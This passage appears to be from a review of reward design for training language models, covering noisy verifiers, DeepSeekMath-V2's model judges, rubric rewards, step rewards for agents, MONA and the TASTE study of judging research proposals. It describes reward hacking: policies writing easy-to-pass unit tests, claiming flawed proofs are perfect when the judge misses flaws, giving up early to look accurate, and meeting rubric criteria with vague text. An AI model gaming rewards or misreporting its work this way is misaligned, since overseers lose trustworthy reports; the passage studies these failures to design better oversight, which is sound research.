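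*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) supports part of this account. It finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's outputs are. Less variety does not necessarily mean better reasoning, since a policy can also become more certain of a poor solution. The paper also disputes contamination as the explanation for its own results, because its training data did not appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources.

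*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that random rewards can also improve models from different families, namely OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the starting model and the prompts. When the researchers trained OLMo-2 on meaningless strings of tokens, the results depended strongly on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came first. They suggest that the prompt brings out useful behaviour the model already has, and that some of the random updates happen to reinforce it.

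These explanations are compatible, and how much each contributes probably differs between models. In all of them, the random reward contains no information about mathematics, so a rise in test scores after RLVR does not by itself show that the policy learned anything from the verifier. A much better test is to compare the results with those of a run that uses random rewards, on more than one family of models and on problems newer than their pretraining text.

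### Correcting for a noisy verifier

If a developer knows how often a verifier errs, it is possible to adjust the rewards. In *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, 2025), the corrected reward is

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the verifier's reward, $\rho^+$ its false positive rate and $\rho^-$ its false negative rate. If $\rho^+$ is 10% and $\rho^-$ is 20%, an accepted answer earns 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. Correct answers pass 80% of the time and wrong ones 10%, so their average rewards are 1 and 0, the same as a perfect verifier would give.

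This correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation cancels any uniform shift or rescaling of the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either used a variant called Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the mean, or replaced the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without noise.

They estimated the error rates of existing reward models on a sample with known answers. When a small Llama model was trained against one of these reward models, correcting for the estimated errors raised its GSM8K accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming tasks, the largest gain was 1.5 points.

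The formula makes the reason for these gains look clearer than it is. When all prompts share one pair of error rates, the correction in Dr. GRPO multiplies every advantage by the same number (1.7 for the reward model in the Llama example). This strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty but does not change which answers the policy should prefer, so a weaker KL penalty might have had much the same effect. Gupta and Joshi also note that the experiments left out clipping and that restoring it in a short test improved the uncorrected runs by about 6 points.

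Zhu and Kang tested a related correction using the true error rates. When half the answer keys were wrong, neither this correction nor four other modified algorithms consistently beat plain GRPO. On the database questions, models trained with the correction remained 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than those trained on corrected data. The method assumes that errors occur at random, but a wrong key affects the same problem every time, and an average error rate does not show which keys are wrong.

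A more direct approach is to correct individual judgements. TinyV is a small language model that rechecks answers rejected by a rule-based program. In one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, it raised the trained policy's average score from 51.8 to 54.5. Rechecking only the rejected answers restores rewards for correct ones, but it does not fix the program's false positives, and the second checker may add new ones.

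## 2025 to 2026: human judgement where no program can check the work

A second checker can correct an answer matcher's mistakes, but no answer matcher can grade a proof written in ordinary mathematical language, because the reasoning is the whole answer. DeepSeek's researchers left proofs out of R1's training data for this reason and returned to them in November 2025. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts grade a sample of proofs, trained a model to grade as they did, and used that model's scores as the reward for writing new proofs.

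### Learning to grade from experts

The researchers collected 17,503 problems from maths competitions and had an earlier DeepSeek model write and revise an attempted proof for each. Experts scored a random sample of the attempts, giving 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to sound proofs with small errors or missing details, and 0 to proofs with a fatal error or a serious gap.

A language model learned from these scores through reinforcement learning. It reads a proof, writes an analysis that lists any faults, and ends with a score. Shao and colleagues call it a verifier, but it is a model judge. If the expert's score is $s$ and the judge's is $s'$, the judge earns

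$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(1 - |s' - s|\big)$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the analysis has the required layout and 0 otherwise. A judge that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0 therefore receives a reward of 0.5.

A judge can earn this reward by giving the right score for the wrong reason. Suppose an expert gives a proof 0 because it divides by a quantity that could be zero. If the judge overlooks the division but also gives 0, citing a sign error that isn't there, it still earns the full reward, just as the fraction sum with its cancelled digits passes an answer matcher.

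Experts therefore also scored a set of the judge's analyses, according to whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these ratings, and its prediction became a third factor in the judge's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

$R_{\text{score}}$ is the earlier term $1 - |s' - s|$. Because the factors multiply, an analysis that invents a sign error and has an $R_{\text{meta}}$ of 0 gets no reward, however accurate its score. On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained just as accurate.

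Both quality figures came from the meta-verifier rather than a person. The judge had been trained to raise this score, so part of the gain could come from analyses that the meta-verifier scores higher but that are no better. Measuring how much would require new expert ratings.

### A policy that grades its own proofs

When the researchers asked the proof-writing policy to assess its own work, it tended to call a proof correct even if the judge easily found flaws. They therefore trained it to write a proof followed by an honest assessment. With $s$ now standing for the judge's score and $s'$ for the policy's own, the reward for correctly formatted output is

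$$R = 0.76\, s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\, R_{\text{meta}}$$

If the meta-verifier fully accepts the policy's assessment, this gives:

| Judge's score | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When the judge can see a fatal flaw in a proof, a policy earns more by admitting the flaw than by hiding it, and far more by fixing it. But if the judge misses the flaw and gives the proof 1, a policy that claims the proof is perfect earns 1.00, while one that admits the flaw and scores itself 0 earns 0.76. The formula rewards agreement with the judge, so it rewards honesty only when the judge is right.

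### Replacing the experts' labels

As the policy improved, its errors became more subtle and experts needed longer to find them. The researchers first gave the experts several of the judge's analyses to work from, then automated the labelling:

1. The judge writes many independent analyses of each new proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each reported fault several times, and a majority of these checks must confirm it.
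3. If enough confirmed analyses support the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score. If no analysis reports a confirmed fault, it gets 1. The system discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

Repetition helps because one analysis often misses a subtle flaw. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding it, 20 independent analyses will find it at least once 88% of the time. Repetition also produces more false alarms. If each analysis has a 5% chance of reporting a fault that doesn't exist, at least one of the 20 will do so 64% of the time. The second step is therefore needed to check the reported faults, which is easier than finding them, for both models and people.

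In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts' labels. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels aligned well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they describe the agreement only in general terms. If the judge always misses a type of flaw, running more analyses cannot reveal it, and the judge's labels would train its successor to miss it too.

### The results, and what was left for people

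Experts graded the finished system's best proofs from three competitions. It solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of six and part of a fifth from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. Both were gold-medal results. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. These were strong results for November 2025, but AI can now solve harder problems than those set in competitions. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

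The scores came from both training and a very large search. For each problem, the system began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed every check, and on the other problems the policy usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. These results are better evidence of the judge's accuracy than the rise from 0.85 to 0.96, because outside experts supplied the comparison, but they cover only 24 problems.

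By the end, people no longer labelled the training data, but they had set the standard that the judge applied. Under the grading instructions, a proof that cites a published result without proving it cannot get full marks, though a journal editor would usually accept the citation. The definition of a complete proof is therefore partly a convention that someone had to choose. Experts had also supplied the first scores for proofs and for analyses, checked the automatic labels and graded the final results.

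In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe five levels of decreasing human involvement. At the first level, people judge each output. At the second, models apply human standards to new outputs, and at the third, rewards no longer depend on human evaluation. At the fourth, models also generate their own tasks, and at the fifth, policy, rewards and tasks all develop together. DeepSeekMath-V2 moved from the first level to the second during training. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence.

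In mathematics, a proof checker can provide independent evidence by verifying a proof written in a formal language. Another system, Seed-Prover, also solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems, and it wrote its proofs in such a language. Most other kinds of work have no formal language that would allow this kind of check.

### Rubrics instead of a single verdict

The experts' three-level scale is a simple rubric, a written list of what good work must contain. Developers can also write a separate rubric for each prompt. People or a language model write the criteria, a model judge marks each one as met or not, and a formula combines the marks. A common choice is a weighted average:

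$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the output meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. A rubric for the bridge summary, written for commuters, might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the dates of the closure | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives the diversion route | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives the cause | 1 | 0 | 1 |
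| Contains no false statement | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.9** | **0.4** |

The rubric records why A is better, which a preference comparison would not. A developer who wants summaries for taxpayers can change the weights without collecting new labels. The principles in Constitutional AI served a similar purpose, but the same short list applied to every prompt.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) directly compared checklist scores with preference reward models as sources of reward. A model turned each user's instruction into a checklist, and a model judge, together with small programs where possible, scored answers against it. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these scores improved its results on all five benchmarks in the study. None of the alternatives improved all five, including training on scores from existing preference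 reward models. The checklist method gained 4 points on FollowBench's strictest measure, 6 on InFoBench and 3 on Arena-Hard.

The first two of those benchmarks suit the method because, like a checklist, they test whether an answer meets every requirement in a detailed instruction. The smaller gain on Arena-Hard is more informative about general quality, although a model judge scored that test too.

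Written criteria seem to help beyond whatever benefit comes from using a capable model as the judge. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) trained policies on medical and scientific questions, and those rewarded through rubrics did better than those rewarded by a model judge that gave each answer one overall score.

A weighted average lets strengths make up for failures. In the example, a summary that gives the dates, the route and the cause but invents a death on the bridge would still score 0.7, well above the accurate summary B. Multiplying the criteria, as DeepSeek's formula for its judge does, prevents this but gives the policy no credit for partial success. A rubric also doesn't reward qualities that its author forgot, and a policy can meet a criterion without serving its purpose, for instance by adding a vague sentence about "possible diversions".

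### Marking the steps of an agent

AI agents that use tools raise a further problem, since some of their mistakes, such as sending the wrong email or deleting a file, cannot be undone, unlike an error that a model catches in the middle of a calculation. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people judge 8,509 steps in 1,000 attempts at web research, customer service and other tasks as correct, neutral or wrong, as in PRM800K. "Neutral" here covered reasonable exploration that led nowhere, such as opening a valid link to a page that no longer exists.

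PRM800K's raters stopped at the first error, but the raters here continued past it. They marked every later step that depended on a mistake as wrong until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated. Raters are often unsure how to mark a sensible step that builds on a false premise, and this rule removes that doubt.

Two experts marked each attempt and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Since most steps in a typical attempt are correct, they would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

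$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. The reported kappa of 0.767 implies that $p_e$ was about 53%, so the experts' agreement was 77% of the way from chance to perfect. In DeepMind's 2022 study, almost the same rate of agreement gave a kappa of only 0.34 because chance agreement was much higher.

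The experts could see official solutions and the labels that three language models had given, which could have inflated their agreement. Fan and colleagues argue that the experts did not simply copy the models, because the final labels matched those of the three models on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps. They also had a separate group mark 100 of the attempts again without the models' labels, and this group matched the original labels 84.06% of the time. That is high enough to rule out heavy copying, but the drop of five points may reflect a mild influence.

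Of 20 language models tested as judges, the best, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps. It correctly identified the first error, or the absence of one, in only 65.8% of attempts. The two judges that Fan and colleagues examined closely too often labelled steps correct, and had the most trouble with neutral steps. Rewards from either judge would therefore tend to reinforce wasted or harmful actions.

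The agent with the lowest success rate of the five had a relatively high share of steps labelled correct, because it gave up early on difficult tasks and so had less time to make mistakes. Rewarding a policy for its share of correct steps could therefore teach it to give up.

Combining the two kinds of judgement worked better in a small test that involved choosing one of eight attempts at each task. Choosing an attempt that the best judge for this purpose predicted would succeed gave the right answer 56.6% of the time. Using the step marks to choose among such attempts raised this to 64.2%. The published percentages all fit a test of 53 questions, which would make the difference four questions.

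### Rewarding an agent's steps in training

An action's immediate result can be used to reward that step. OpenClaw-RL, by Wang and colleagues, does this for agents that write code or operate a computer, and also trains assistants on their users' replies. For the agents, a judge model reads each action with its result, such as an error message or a passing test, and rates the action several times. The most common rating becomes the reward for that step.

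An action can fail without producing an error message. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to mark a risk zone around proposed roads on a map of deforestation. Its code ran, reported success and saved the picture, but the zone was missing. A general reward model accepted the step. Such models also wrongly penalised an agent for guessing a wrong column name in an unfamiliar file, although the agent learned what the file contained from the resulting error.

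Qiu and colleagues trained a judge with 4 billion parameters that can run its own code to inspect the data before giving a score. The judge gives harmless exploration a separate, neutral score. Policies trained with its step rewards did better on two data-analysis benchmarks than policies trained on outcomes alone.

Chen and colleagues, whose model judge marks progress, errors and repairs, use a fixed rule to turn these marks into rewards. The rule treats a task as a set of conditions, some of which depend on others. Suppose an agent has to buy a lotion of a certain size and scent below a certain price. The size and scent matter only if the product is a lotion, while the price limit applies regardless. The agent's progress is

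$$\Phi = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} S_i\, w_i, \qquad w_i = e^{-\lambda d_i}$$

$M$ is the number of conditions, and $S_i$ is 1 if the agent has met condition $i$. The weight $w_i$ is 1 unless condition $i$ depends on a broken condition, in which case $d_i$ is the number of links between the two. The reward for each step is the change in $\Phi$.

If all four conditions hold, $\Phi$ is 1. If the agent then swaps the lotion for a body wash, the product type counts as 0, the size and scent drop to 0.37 each (with $\lambda = 1$), and the price keeps its full weight. $\Phi$ falls to 0.43, so the step's reward is −0.57. Choosing the lotion again restores $\Phi$ to 1 and earns +0.57, so the policy gains nothing by making a mistake and then repairing it.

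In most of their runs, Chen and colleagues limited each step's reward to between −0.3 and +0.3, and they acknowledge that this can break the guarantee. In the example, the penalty for the swap would then be only 0.3. If the agent removed the body wash in one step and confirmed the lotion in the next, it could receive 0.3 and then 0.25, a net gain of 0.25 from making an error and fixing it. The separate reward for completing the task discourages such detours. In simulated household tasks, the method raised the success rate by up to 10 points over the method it builds on, with the same training budget.

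### Rewarding foresight instead of results

In Chen and colleagues' household and shopping experiments, a step also receives credit for rewards that arrive later, as in most reinforcement learning. A policy can therefore learn to take an early step that looks harmless but makes a later exploit possible. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to remove this incentive. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The two kinds of credit for an action at time $t$ are

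$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + a_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ is a discount for later rewards, and $a_t$ is an overseer's approval. The overseer, which can be a person or a model, predicts how useful the action will be. The action's later results never change its reward, so training does not reinforce a plan for succeeding in a way the overseer did not foresee.

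In one experiment, a language model wrote unit tests for a programming task, then wrote code and was rewarded if the code passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Under MONA, the reward for the tests depended only on a judge's opinion of their quality, so weak tests no longer helped, and the model did not learn to write them.

DeepMind's 2022 maths study had used the same principle when it treated each reasoning step as a separate episode. MONA does not prevent exploits that fit into a single step, such as writing tests that merely look thorough. It also makes the policy somewhat less capable, because the policy cannot learn a good move that the overseer fails to recognise. The method's usefulness therefore depends on the accuracy of the overseer's forecasts, which are hardest to make for work such as research, where years may pass before anyone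 knows which idea was worth pursuing.

### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

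At first, the researchers' preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion matched 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs that such a researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree on these 77% of the time. A more common measure, which requires another researcher to have scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs.

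The discussions showed why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. More often, they had different expectations about what would work (23%) or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently (21%). Closer reading or a longer rubric does not resolve these differences.

The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of the 92 pairs, and the others did no better than chance. The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 was clearly below the human estimate but only just above chance. If all 19 models had guessed at random, the best would be expected to score about 60%. Fable 5's improvement from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer is stronger evidence of real ability.

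Fable 5 was less accurate when both proposals answered the same question. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs written for different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the 18 same-question pairs right. Researchers and models were both instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 points.

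A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* calculated that researchers spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. More time might change some of the researchers' labels and some of the models' answers.

General ability does not seem to carry over to this task. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Sarah Wang reports a rerun in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026), in which two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

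Other recent studies seem to contradict this. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas from 12 fields. GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts', compared with 0.57 between the experts. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts' scores for 50 proposals had a correlation of 0.56 with each other, and the three best model judges reached 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. But an average is less noisy than one person's scores, so a third expert who resembled the first two would be expected to reach about 0.63 with it. Those model judges were therefore still somewhat worse than a human expert.

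*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports weaker results for model judges. It compares ratings by three older models with 25,139 ratings by scientists, and no model had a correlation with the scientists above 0.35 on any quality. Agreement between models also does not show that they agree with people. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two frontier models labelling research questions agreed with a kappa of 0.60, while two human readers, one of them not an expert, agreed with a kappa of only 0.17.

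Much of the contrast probably comes from what the judges had to compare. The ideas in *InsightPro* came from six systems and those in *IdeaScientist* from nine, so a judge could do fairly well by telling a strong system's work from a weak one's. All the proposals in TASTE came from the same model, and the judges did worst when two proposals answered the same question.

GRPO depends on this kind of comparison because it computes advantages from differences in reward between one policy's answers to the same prompt. A judge that can only separate good systems from bad ones therefore provides very little training signal. If a judge with the bias found in TASTE supplied the reward, the policy would probably learn to answer the question more literally before it learned to propose better research.
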